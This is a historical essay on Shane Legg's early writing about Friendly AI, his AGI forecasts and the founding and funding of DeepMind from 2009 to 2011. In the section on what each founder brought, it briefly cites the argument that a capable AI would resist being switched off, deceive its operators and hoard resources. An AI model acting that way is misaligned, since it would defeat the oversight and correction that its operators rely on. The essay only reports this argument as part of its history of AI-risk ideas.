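Legg argued about Friendly AI in public well before he finished his thesis. He kept a blog, the Vetta Project (vetta.org), where readers could also find his papers and talk slides. The posts that other writers cite run from September 2006, when he was a doctoral student in Lugano, to 31 December 2011, when DeepMind was more than a year old. They record what he thought at the time, whereas most accounts of his early beliefs come from interviews he gave much later.

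The readers known to have responded to Legg's blog already took AGI seriously. Goertzel, Legg's old employer at Webmind, cited two posts in a journal article. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, quoted at length from a late 2009 post containing Legg's forecast, which he had found through Josh Hall, another writer on AI. In it, Legg said he had asked a quantum physicist at University College London about claims that the brain relies on quantum effects, and the physicist thought they were "a lot of bull". Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to be what held AGI back. He then reviewed research on how the brain learns from reward, compared it with computer scientists' algorithms, and estimated when machines would reach the human level.

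### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI whose makers could prove it friendly, either mathematically or by very tight verbal reasoning. Legg attacked the idea in two posts, "Friendly AI is bunk" on 9 September 2006 and "Unprovability of friendly AI" six days later. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, cite both posts for the point that friendliness is harder to formalise than it looks. A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and moral philosophers have long failed to produce one for human morality. Goertzel and Pitt add that the proof would probably need big advances in several branches of mathematics, and that it might also need a formal description of the physical world, for which physics does not yet have a complete theory.

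Legg also wanted to show that such a proof was impossible. *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), a conference paper on the same subject as chapter 5 of his thesis, used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that mathematics has limited power to analyse prediction algorithms "and indeed intelligent systems in general". He thought he had a sketch of a similar proof about Friendly AI. According to Artir (2016), who shares Legg's doubts in the blog post *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, the sketch turned out not to be solid.

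A commenter on Artir's post, jsevillamol, reconstructed the argument from an outline and pointed to a gap in it. A proof that a machine is both powerful and safe is also a proof that it is powerful, so if incompleteness rules out proving that it is powerful, it rules out proving both. But someone could still prove that if the machine is powerful, then it is safe. Turing's result about whether programs finish leaves a similar gap, because anyone can prove that a program that only prints one letter and stops will finish. A result about programs in general does not prevent someone from writing a particular program together with a proof about it.

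Artir replied that the blog sketch and the theorem in the thesis are independent, so the failure of one does not affect the other. The theorem also cannot be used to fix the sketch, because it is about how well a program predicts, not what the program does with its predictions.

Yudkowsky later explained what he wanted proofs for, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He was not after absolute safety. He was worried about a machine that rewrites itself many times, with a fresh chance of disaster each time. If each rewrite has an independent probability ε of going fatally wrong, the chance of surviving N of them is

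(1 − ε)^N

If ε, the chance that a rewrite changes the system's goals, is 1%, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand. It would be hard to make ε small enough through ordinary testing. A proof that each new version keeps the old one's goals might do it, because the rewriting happens inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

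Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about whether proof is possible, because Legg's sketch failed and a proof about rewriting avoids much of the difficulty of describing the outside world. Legg was more convincing on whether proof would be enough or would come in time. A guarantee that a machine will keep its goals helps little if the goals are wrong, and nobody has yet written down the right ones in a form that a proof could use.

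These posts show that by September 2006 Legg knew the Singularity Institute's programme well enough to attack it, using mathematics he had developed at IDSIA. He had probably been discussing the danger for some time. In a 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had known "Dario" since about 2005 and that they had talked on and off about AGI safety. He presumably meant Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The harsh title of the first post does not mean that Legg dismissed the danger. Less than two years later, he was recommending the institute to readers of his thesis.

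### Safety first or AGI first?

Legg and Yudkowsky argued again in the autumn of 2008, a few months after the thesis defence, this time about strategy. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how he realised in late 2002 that his early plans for AI would have been disastrous if they had worked. He had told himself, as other AGI researchers did, that if he slowed down to work on safety, a more careless project would win. He came to distrust this reasoning. He thought researchers could easily imagine reading about a rival's success in the newspapers, but the prospect of killing everyone by their own mistake did not feel as real to them. He also thought that being the most careful project does not help if it is still not careful enough. He decided that the only safe rule was not to proceed until he knew that doing so was safe.

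Legg replied in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He took Yudkowsky's plan to be to solve Friendly AI completely before building a powerful AGI, and he called this risky. He argued that someone working on friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so another team would build one first.

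Yudkowsky answered that these were not separate jobs, because Friendly AI research was AGI research that excluded unstable designs. He wrote that "Do the right thing" was not a module that could be added later, because "it is the AI." He had already found a handful of basic problems that other AGI researchers were ignoring, each of which looked fatal to him.

Legg accepted the description but thought it made the institute's position worse. The institute was one small group among many, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. He thought its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity unless it finished first. His own aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine anyway, he preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would.

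Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, had objected that there is no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing that the outcome is good. But when Legg put his preference in terms of probabilities, Nesov partly agreed. He wrote that a plan with a known 1% chance of success is a poor design for a Friendly AI, but still a design, and that someone should use it if the alternative is near-certain doom.

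At this point the disagreement is mostly about numbers. Suppose that a careful team can finish early with a machine that has a 5% chance of being safe, or spend ten more years and raise the chance to 60%. If rivals finish in the meantime, their machine has a 1% chance of being safe. Let r be the probability that they do. The chance of a good outcome from waiting is

(1 − r) · 0.60 + r · 0.01

With r at 80%, this comes to about 13%, so waiting is much better than going early, even though the team will usually lose the race. Going early is better only if r is above about 93%. Legg's position holds only if rivals are very close or safety research improves the odds only slowly. Yudkowsky thought a machine built without a finished theory had almost no chance of being safe, which would reduce the 5% to nearly nothing and make waiting better at almost any r.

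Much of Legg's argument has held up. The institute never became a serious contender to build AGI, and much of the later safety work needed real systems to study. For example, when Patel asked about Google DeepMind's approach in 2023, Legg listed work such as interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a trained model), red teaming (trying to make it misbehave) and tests for dangerous capabilities. But he was wrong to think that a group that loses the race to build AGI will have little influence. He himself borrowed the institute's concept of Friendly AI when he warned a London audience in 2009.

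Yudkowsky was right that safety has to be part of the design, and Legg later took nearly the same view. He told Patel that trying to contain or limit a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy", and that people would have to make it ethical from the start. Yudkowsky's suspicion of racing is harder to dismiss now than it was in 2008. Legg said DeepMind had probably sped up AI progress somewhat, though he thought much of that progress would have come before long anyway.

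### A plan for several teams

In 2009 Legg turned his criticism into a proposal in a post called "Funding safe AGI". *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the central passage. As an outsider, Legg had the impression that the Singularity Institute considered AGI too dangerous for anything except one centrally coordinated project working towards a provably correct system. He compared this to "betting on one horse". He suggested that the institute become something like a venture capital company for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones, while developing general ideas about safety. Once a team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

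This plan answers his own complaint that nobody can secure a machine without knowing how it works. It also depends on someone noticing serious progress while there is still time to act. Incentives are another problem, because a team that must show progress or lose its funding has a reason to put off safety work that slows it down. DeepMind, which Legg helped to start the following year, was a single team and not a parent organisation, but his idea of keeping safety in the background until AGI comes close is relevant to what the company did.

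### The Halloween talk

Legg gave his talk "Machine Super Intelligence" at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that Legg presented 43 slides to an audience of 50 at a meeting of UKH+, a transhumanist group. The programme, in an events listing by the user estropico (2009), closely follows the thesis, going from the definition of intelligence through Solomonoff induction and AIXI to the brain. It ends with the question "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?"

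The first thirty or so slides took about 100 minutes, with many interruptions from the audience. Those slides covered MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that was then learning simple games. Later slides covered neural networks and the brain. Legg reported that researchers could switch parts of the brain's reward system on and off in genetically modified mice. He had asked several of them whether they would understand that system well by 2020, and they typically said they would long before then.

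On the last slide, Legg set out what he called "the Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. In Wood's account it started from three assumptions:

1. Desktop computers with petaflop power, a thousand trillion operations per second, will be widely available.
2. Researchers will have powerful algorithms that "explain and replicate deep belief networks".
3. Researchers will understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well.

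A deep belief network is a neural network that learns one layer at a time, with each layer finding patterns in the output of the layer below. Wood's wording of the second assumption is odd, because deep belief networks were themselves algorithms and did not need to be replicated. Legg's blog post of a few weeks later, as quoted by Al Fin, is clearer. Legg thought the brain as a whole looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". He expected researchers to settle soon how its reward system learns, but the cortex would be "the really tough nut to crack". He expected neuroscientists who studied the cortex to be of little use to AGI for at least five years, but guessed that within ten years deep belief networks and related methods would produce models good enough to do the cortex's job. The two assumptions therefore describe parts of one design, which copies the brain's reward system and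 uses machine learning in place of the cortex.

Legg concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and that those with promising results would gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which would by then reach an exaflop (a thousand petaflops). Wood describes how this could produce a superintelligence that nobody had planned for. A program that was almost at the human level on a desktop machine would suddenly have a thousand times the computing power. If all of that went into speed, it could do a year's thinking in about nine hours.

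The problem was that there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then. According to Wood, Legg observed that even the people working on Friendly AI did not expect significant progress in time. Dirk Bruere, a reader of Wood's blog, commented that people can probably create Friendly AI only once they understand AGI, which may be too late. Legg held both views. He had told Yudkowsky that safety work needs a concrete design, and he now expected that design to appear shortly before the disaster in the future he described. His proposal to develop safety ideas in the background until a team makes serious progress might not work if the Halloween scenario came true, because the last step could happen too quickly.

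The talk was much more alarming than the thesis. In the thesis, Legg argued from a small probability, gave no date for superintelligence and did not describe the nightmare scenario. By the autumn of 2009 he had named a decade, described a route to sudden superintelligence and identified a specific piece of research that was missing. He still did not explain on the slide why an unfriendly machine would do harm, but he could rely on an audience that knew the term "unfriendly".

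Wood links the thirty slides that include MC-AIXI to the second assumption, and the later slides on restricted Boltzmann machines to the third. This is probably a mistake, since restricted Boltzmann machines are the building blocks of deep belief networks. None of the assumptions depends on AIXI. Legg spent much of the afternoon on the theory from Lugano, but his warning drew on computer hardware, neural networks and the neuroscience he was studying in London.

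### How the scenario turned out

Legg was a little too optimistic about desktop computers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, an expensive gaming card released in 2022, performed about 83 trillion operations per second, or a twelfth of a petaflop, at standard 32-bit precision. At the 8-bit precision that many neural networks can tolerate, its advertised peak was over a petaflop. A desktop could therefore reach a petaflop for AI work by the early 2020s, but such machines were not widespread. Legg was more accurate about supercomputers, as Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed an exaflop in 2022. Al Fin reported that he predicted exaflop machines would be "commonplace" by 2020, which would have been badly wrong, but this may be a loose paraphrase, since the slide listed such speeds only for supercomputers.

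The second assumption was right that neural networks would become extremely powerful, but wrong about which kind. During the 2010s, researchers largely abandoned deep belief networks in favour of deep networks that learn all their layers together. Legg told Patel that the large language models of 2023 fitted the ideas in his thesis well, because they are very good sequence predictors and AIXI is a predictor with search and a reward signal added. If "explain" was part of the assumption, that part was wrong, because researchers still had only a limited understanding of what the networks had learned.

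Neuroscientists made progress on the brain's reward system, but less than Legg's informants had promised. In late 2009 he wrote that the evidence pointed to several competing versions of temporal difference learning, and that the picture "should clear up in the next year or so". More than ten years later, researchers were still debating what the brain's dopamine signals represent. The delay made little difference to AI, because the leading systems of the early 2020s learned mainly by predicting text, and building them didn't require a detailed model of the brain's reward system.

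Many groups were indeed working towards AGI by then, and those with promising results did get far more computing power. But they had trained their models in data centres for years, using more computing power with each generation. The most frightening part of the scenario, a program's sudden jump from a desktop to a machine a thousand times faster, did not happen because the algorithms had not matured on small computers.

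Legg's prediction about safety came true, as there was no practical theory of Friendly AI in the early 2020s. In 2023 he told TIME there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

### The forecast for 2028

In a late-2009 blog post, Legg estimated that human-level AI would arrive around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was leaving the forecast unchanged "once again". He gave it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened.

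A log-normal distribution suits waiting times because it cannot go below zero and has a long tail to the right. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. The mode is the likeliest value, the median splits the probability in half, and the long tail pulls the mean above both:

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Legg did not state when the clock starts. If it starts at the end of 2011, the mode is 14 years away and the mean 17. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ:

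17 / 14 = e^(3σ²/2), so σ² = (2/3) · ln(17/14) ≈ 0.129 and σ ≈ 0.36

From the mode, μ = ln 14 + 0.129 ≈ 2.77. The median is therefore about 15.9 years after the end of 2011, which is late in 2027. The probability that human-level AGI arrives by the end of 2026, 15 years after the post, is

Φ((ln 15 − 2.77) / 0.36) ≈ Φ(−0.17) ≈ 43%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The choice of starting date matters little. With the clock starting at the end of 2001, the figure would be about 45%.

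Journalists usually shorten Legg's forecast to a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is close to the median of his log-normal curve but leaves out the rest of it. The curve reaches 10% in early 2022 and 90% in 2037. In a LessWrong interview, also in 2011, Legg put the probability at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The two forecasts roughly agree on the median but differ by more than a decade on the 90% point, so the exact shape of the curve is only a rough guide to his views.

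Sources also give different dates for the forecast's origin. TIME mentions both the 2011 interview and Legg's own much earlier date, which he told Patel was around 2001. Al Fin's quotations show that a version was public by late 2009. The phrase "once again" in the 2011 post suggests that Legg restated it at least once in between, which would explain why some people date it to 2010. These dates are compatible if Legg formed the view around 2001 and published it repeatedly from 2009.

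Legg explained in 2023 that he had expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades. This would make algorithms that can use a lot of both more valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. During the 2020s, such algorithms could learn from more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big things to follow. This closely matches how large language models came about, so hindsight may have shaped his memory of what he thought in 2001. The passages that Al Fin quotes from 2009 discuss computing power, the brain and learning algorithms, but not the amount of data.

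Al Fin doubted the forecast because he thought that human intelligence is not algorithmic. He allowed that a machine might still reach the human level by some algorithmic path, but thought it would take longer without a working example to copy. Engineers made much progress in the following years without copying the cortex, which counts against this view. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, also rejected Legg's timetable for years. "Both of them thought I was pretty crazy," Legg told TIME. Both changed their minds in 2023 and began to predict human-level AI within five to 20 years.

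### The proto-AGI, and Legg's view now

In the 2011 post, Legg also wrote that he expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019. This system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, and could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019, learned systems could do each of these things to a basic standard, but no well-known system did them all. The closest match was DeepMind's Gato in 2022, a single network that handled images, text, video games and the movements of a robot arm. Gato did not process sound, and it was weak on problems unlike those in its training. Legg was right about the components but at least two years too early about combining them. In 2023 he told Patel that the next landmark would be models that handle images, video and other kinds of input much more fully, so he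 evidently considered the combination he had expected by 2019 still incomplete.

Legg has kept to his estimate of 2028. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, published by The Decoder in December 2025, reports an interview in which he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by that year, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years later. He would accept that a system had reached AGI if it passed a comprehensive set of tests of typical human tasks and teams of people with full access to the system then failed to find a weak point after months of searching.

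In his interview with Patel, he used AGI to mean a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things that people typically can, which is close to minimal AGI. He may not have meant the same thing by "human level" in 2011. If he meant full AGI, his forecast has slipped into the early 2030s.

If the target is the same, he has become more optimistic, even though the headline number has not changed. His 2011 curve puts about 36% of the probability before the end of 2025 and 57% before the end of 2028. Once 2025 has passed without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next three years should be

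(0.57 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 33%

Legg's 50% at that point was well above the odds his old forecast implied. Whether AGI has arrived in 2028 will be weak evidence of how good either forecast was, since even odds are compatible with either outcome. Legg told Patel he expects someone to tell him in 2029 that he was wrong, and that he will remind them he only said 50%.

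## How DeepMind was founded and funded, 2009–2011

When Legg gave his Halloween talk in 2009, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London (UCL). Demis Hassabis, a former games designer, finished a doctorate in neuroscience at UCL that year. They met at the Gatsby Unit and founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Hassabis led the lab until the summer of 2026, when he became chairman in what Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) calls a "shock exit".

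Much of what outsiders know about the founding comes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis (Penguin Press, March 2026). According to the book's page at the Council on Foreign Relations, the US think tank where Mallaby works, he spent over thirty hours talking with Hassabis and also drew on Suleyman, who had fallen out with Hassabis. These are first-hand memories, but the interviews began in late 2022, twelve years after the founding. By then everyone involved knew that people would ask how seriously DeepMind had taken the risks.

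### The 2009 lecture

In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that a speech by Legg in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". He described an online video in which Legg explains that better algorithms, more data and faster computers are leading to an intelligence explosion. Towards the end, Legg smiles as he warns that people will not be able to control the result. When someone in the audience objects that he has described a threat to humanity without offering a remedy, Legg repeats the question of how to stop it and giggles. Mallaby thinks people laugh at such moments because they find their own annihilation absurd.

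This was probably the Halloween talk at Birkbeck. Wood reported that Legg's website linked to YouTube videos of the event, and that talk also ended with a warning and no remedy. But in Mallaby's account Legg predicted superintelligence for 2030, while the last slide at Birkbeck was about the early 2020s. Mallaby may have been thinking of Legg's forecast of human-level AI by 2028, or of a similar lecture Legg gave elsewhere that year.

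If it was the Birkbeck talk, "caused" is probably too strong, since the lecture more likely gave Hassabis a partner than the idea. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the August 2010 conference where he hoped to find an investor. Taken literally, that means he began in August 2009, more than two months before Halloween. The year may be approximate, since most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously and Hassabis refused to talk to him. But Hassabis had been interested in AI for much longer. Charles Matthews, a Go master who knew him as a student at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis already had a plan at 20, and believed that certain things had to be in place before he could work on AI at the level he wanted.

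### What each founder brought

Legg's definition of intelligence gave the new lab the goal of building a single agent that does well at many different tasks, rather than separate programs for chess and translation. He also expected AGI around 2028, early enough that one company might build it within its founders' careers. In an interview with Harry Stebbings, Hassabis recalled that Legg was writing blog posts predicting when AGI would arrive when almost nobody was working on AI and most people considered it a dead end. Hassabis added that his own expectations had not really changed since then.

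Legg's worry about AI risk is well documented for 2008 and 2009, but later writers have embellished it. tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), an unofficial summary of Mallaby's book, credits the end of Legg's thesis with the argument that a capable machine would resist being switched off, deceive its operators and hoard resources, whatever its goal. The thesis does not make that argument, which is usually associated with Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. The mistake may come from the summary rather than from Mallaby, but it makes Legg's contribution in 2009 look more like a finished theory of AI risk than it was.

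Hassabis had been the world's second-best chess player of his age at 13. As a teenager he programmed *Theme Park*, which sold millions of copies, and after Cambridge he founded the games studio Elixir. Its main project was meant to simulate a whole country with about a million citizens, but the game that came out in 2003, after five years of work, covered a single city. According to tianpan.co's summary, Hassabis was so persuasive that his engineers stopped telling him what they couldn't do. He closed the studio in April 2005 and began his doctorate the same year.

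Hassabis studied the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory. He found that people with amnesia caused by damage to it also had trouble imagining new experiences. This suggested that the brain uses the same machinery to recall the past and to construct possible futures. *Science* listed the finding among the breakthroughs of 2007, although Australian researchers questioned it in 2018. Hassabis concluded that a general AI would need a model of the world to simulate what might happen next. AIXI does something similar by definition. Legg had reached much the same picture of an intelligent agent through mathematics as Hassabis had by studying patients with brain damage.

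Suleyman had no technical training. He was the son of a Syrian taxi driver and an English nurse, and his best friend was Hassabis's younger brother. He left Oxford at 19 and helped start the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service. Later he worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London and co-founded a consultancy that applied conflict resolution methods to social problems. Hassabis reportedly pitched DeepMind to him over a game of poker.

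Suleyman was more interested in social harms and who controls a technology than in superintelligence. *Book Review*, published in the newsletter Millicosm and covering Mallaby's book, contrasts Legg, who talked about radical life extension, with Suleyman, who would ask nurses what they needed and learn that it was better pagers. The reviewer thinks Suleyman never believed in a superintelligence that would transform life on Earth. Yet *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same book, describes him as the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. If both are right, the founder who pushed hardest for a formal safeguard had the least connection to Lugano or the Singularity Institute.

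### One elite team in seclusion

In a passage that the LessWrong review quotes, Mallaby writes that Hassabis also imagined gathering "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center" to concentrate on creating a safe superintelligence. Mallaby connects this with the "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world in which one body has the final say. The reasoning is that a single team with no close rivals can stop when something looks dangerous. If several teams are near the goal, any team that stops risks losing to one that continues, so they all have a reason to cut corners.

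Hassabis had two models, *Ender's Game* and the Manhattan Project. *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel he read during his doctorate, is about a boy genius whom the military trains on a space station to save humanity. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs at a secret site in New Mexico. Mallaby said in the *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, held by his think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations, that Hassabis liked the location of DeepMind's first office in London because it was near the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Mallaby's retelling, Hassabis concluded that "we are the new Manhattan Project."

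The Manhattan Project is an odd precedent for a plan to avoid a race. The United States started it because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and the American monopoly lasted only four years after the war. Secrecy did not prevent a rival programme, and the scientists did not decide how the government used their work.

The single-team plan doesn't seem to have come from Legg. In 2009 he had criticised the Singularity Institute for what he took to be the same idea, and had proposed backing several teams instead. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the "Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safety. Hassabis could have reached that view on his own. In 2010 hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI, so the first serious team would have been the only one.

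It is also unclear how much of a plan this was in 2010. Mallaby writes that the idea came up periodically in conversation, which could describe either a fantasy or a strategy. No known document from the time sets it out. It also fits badly with what the founders did that year, because they started a company in central London and sold shares in it to investors on another continent, who expected to hear about its progress.

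### Why they started a company

The founders could have stayed at UCL, where Legg already had a research post. The available accounts describe the company they wanted more fully than their reasons for deciding against a university. Hodson writes that Hassabis hoped to combine a startup's drive, a great university's brains and plenty of money. According to tianpan.co's summary, he wanted the company to be primarily a research institution.

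The founders probably had practical reasons for starting a company instead of a university group. Funding for such a speculative subject was scarce, as Legg knew from his doctorate. A company can put everyone to work on one goal, while a university group tends to divide its effort because each doctoral student needs a separate thesis and each postdoc needs papers to get the next job. DeepMind had about fifty researchers by 2013, far more than most professors could employ. Hassabis had also run a company before, and Matthews suspects that he founded Elixir mainly to learn how.

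The disadvantage was that investors need their money back. A venture capital fund typically lasts about ten years and has to sell its shares within that time. Legg's median date for human-level AI was 2028, eighteen years after the founding, so even if he was right, DeepMind's first backers would have to sell long before the company reached its goal. Unless its research made a profit along the way, the founders would eventually have to find a rich buyer or list the company on the stock market, and either would give other people a say over what it built. A university could not have been sold this way, though it might never have assembled the team.

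### The mission and the business plan

DeepMind's founding can be dated in several ways. Its name first appeared in public in August 2010, on a slide at the conference where Hassabis was looking for an investor. Its first accounts begin on 23 September 2010 and give its former name as Friars 2022 Limited, which was probably a ready-made company that the founders took over and renamed. Hodson gives the official date as 15 November 2010.

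DeepMind's mission is usually quoted as "solve intelligence", followed by some version of using it to solve everything else. Hodson, writing about five years after the 2014 sale to Google, states that the wording was the same from the start. But in DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis wrote that the mission since the beginning had been "to unlock answers to the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". The two versions mean nearly the same thing, and the founders may well have used the short one in 2010, but neither text is good evidence that they did, because both were written about nine years later.

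The mission treats intelligence as one problem with one solution, which fits Legg's thesis and Hassabis's background equally well. Hodson explains the mission as learning how the brain accomplishes tasks and writing software that can teach itself by the same methods. This is a neuroscientist's programme and does not draw on AIXI. Neither the mission nor Hodson's explanation mentions safety, though Google DeepMind's present mission, to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, at least alludes to it.

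The founders do not appear to have published their original business plan, so its wording and exact date are unknown. By all accounts, they told investors that the goal was AGI and did not offer a product. Mallaby says that when investors asked what the product was, Hassabis would answer that he was working on the biggest invention in human history. Hodson reports that by the time of the sale to Google, Hassabis had sketched a business model in which DeepMind would design games to pay for its research.

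No known document from 2010 shows that the plan or the pitch included safety, and the claim appears only in later recollections and descriptions. While declining to answer Hodson's detailed questions about its ethics board, DeepMind told him that "ethics oversight and governance has been a priority for us from the earliest days". *Friends From the Old Neighborhood Turn Rivals in Big Tech's A.I. Race*, an article about Hassabis and Suleyman, describes DeepMind as a lab that "was supposed to prevent" a race between profit-driven companies. Mallaby told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI lab began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity.

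These statements may be true. Legg had publicly warned about superintelligence less than a year before the founders looked for money, and he probably mentioned it to his co-founders or their backers. But his worry constrained the company only if it changed the plan, and nothing now known about the 2010 plan shows that it did.

### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summit

London had little money for such a venture. When Hassabis was raising funds for Elixir in the late 1990s, one self-described venture capitalist took him to lunch, plied him with drink and offered him a job as a currency trader. According to a passage from Mallaby's book that Ferriss read out, the closest Hassabis came to a real investor for DeepMind before Thiel was David Gammon, an eccentric financier. Gammon, whose interest was religious, told Mallaby that building AGI was really about "finding God's algorithm".

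Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran the investment firm Founders Fund, was a better prospect. He also paid for the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. The 2010 Summit took place in San Francisco in August. According to the Millicosm review, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, whom Legg already knew from their arguments online. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel. Hodson's account doesn't mention these introductions. In it, Hassabis gave a lecture as an excuse to be there and hoped for one minute with Thiel. The two accounts are compatible, since an introduction could have given Hassabis that minute, but he would still have had to persuade Thiel to invest.

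Hassabis had prepared by reading everything he could find about Thiel, and had learned that Thiel played chess as a junior. He talked to him about why chess is such a good game instead of describing the company. Hassabis thought the game depends on the tension between the bishop and the knight. Players consider them about equally valuable, but they move so differently that exchanging one for the other changes the whole position. Thiel had not thought about chess that way, and invited him to come back the next day for a proper pitch.

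Accounts differ on where Hassabis approached Thiel. The tianpan.co summary places the whole Summit at Thiel's mansion, which must be wrong, because Hodson describes a conference hall on the edge of San Francisco Bay. The New York Times (2023) reports that Hassabis, then 34, walked into a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco town house. He probably gave his lecture in the hall and approached Thiel at the party.

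The lecture was called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". Hassabis argued that researchers had tried two approaches and that both were mistaken. In symbolic AI, which was popular in the 1980s and 1990s, researchers tried to write down the rules of thought by hand, but he considered the mind too subtle for that. Others were trying to copy the brain's physical networks, a task he compared to mapping every star in the universe. He thought they were also working at the wrong level, like someone studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. He proposed copying the brain's general methods instead. Brain scanners had made it possible to study those methods, and recent work suggested that the brain learns partly by replaying experiences during sleep to extract general principles.

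Hassabis rejected brain simulation, the route that Legg had discussed in most detail in his thesis. The approach that Hassabis presented under DeepMind's logo came from neuroscience and was closer to the brain-like design that Legg favoured by late 2009. Legg also spoke at the Summit, on universal measures of intelligence, a subject from his theoretical work at Lugano.

### What Thiel bought, and why

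Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, of which Thiel contributed £1.4 million. At the exchange rate of the time this was about $2.2 million, which agrees with Mallaby's figure of two million dollars. Mallaby adds that Thiel got half the company for it. If £1.4 million bought 50%, the whole company was worth £2.8 million after the investment. At the same price the other £0.6 million would have bought

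0.6 / 2.8 ≈ 21%

and the founders would have kept only 29%. It is more likely that the whole round bought about half the company, in which case Thiel's share was 70% of that, or 35%. Hodson also writes that Thiel and other early investors made a return of 5,000% when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million. A gain of fifty times the original stake, plus the stake itself, would give Thiel

$2.2 million × 51 ≈ $112 million

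or about 19% of the sale price. Later rounds would have diluted his share, so this is compatible with either starting point. In any case the founders gave up a great deal for a small sum. Mallaby's explanation is that they had no alternative, because nobody else was "crazy enough" to invest in an AI startup whose first product was more than a decade away.

Thiel's remarks at the 2009 Summit suggest that he invested in DeepMind to speed up AGI rather than to make it safer. Hodson reports that Thiel's biggest fear for the future was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, and that without new technology the economy would decline. He had certainly heard the arguments about the dangers of AI, because he was paying for a conference run by an institute that worked on them. According to the LessWrong review, Thiel also liked DeepMind because hardly anyone else believed in it. He wanted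 the company to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis persuaded him to let it stay in London.

### The other investors

By the time Google bought it in early 2014, DeepMind had raised more than $50 million in total, according to the tianpan.co summary. The public details are patchy, and the second round's size in this table is only what remains after subtracting the other two:

| Round | Date | Total | Known investors |
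|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | £2 million | Thiel (£1.4 million) |
| Second | between 2010 and 2013 | perhaps $20 million | Jaan Tallinn's fund |
| Third | late 2012 or 2013 | just over $25 million | Horizons Ventures ($13.6 million), Founders Fund ($9.2 million), Jaan Tallinn's fund |

Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had become a philanthropist concerned with AI risk, is the only one of these investors whose main interest was clearly safety. Writers often credit him and Thiel together with funding DeepMind. He has corrected this, explaining that his fund was not in the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. That stake was worth about $6 million at the price Google paid. It was large enough for him to be heard but too small to let him block decisions, and he invested too late to influence whether DeepMind would exist. The tianpan.co summary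 calls him an adviser, a role that may have given him more influence than his shares did.

Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder and a partner at Founders Fund, joined DeepMind's board. Nothing in the accounts of the founding years suggests that he joined out of concern for safety. In 2013 he helped Elon Musk look for money to keep Google from buying DeepMind, so by then he probably cared about who controlled it.

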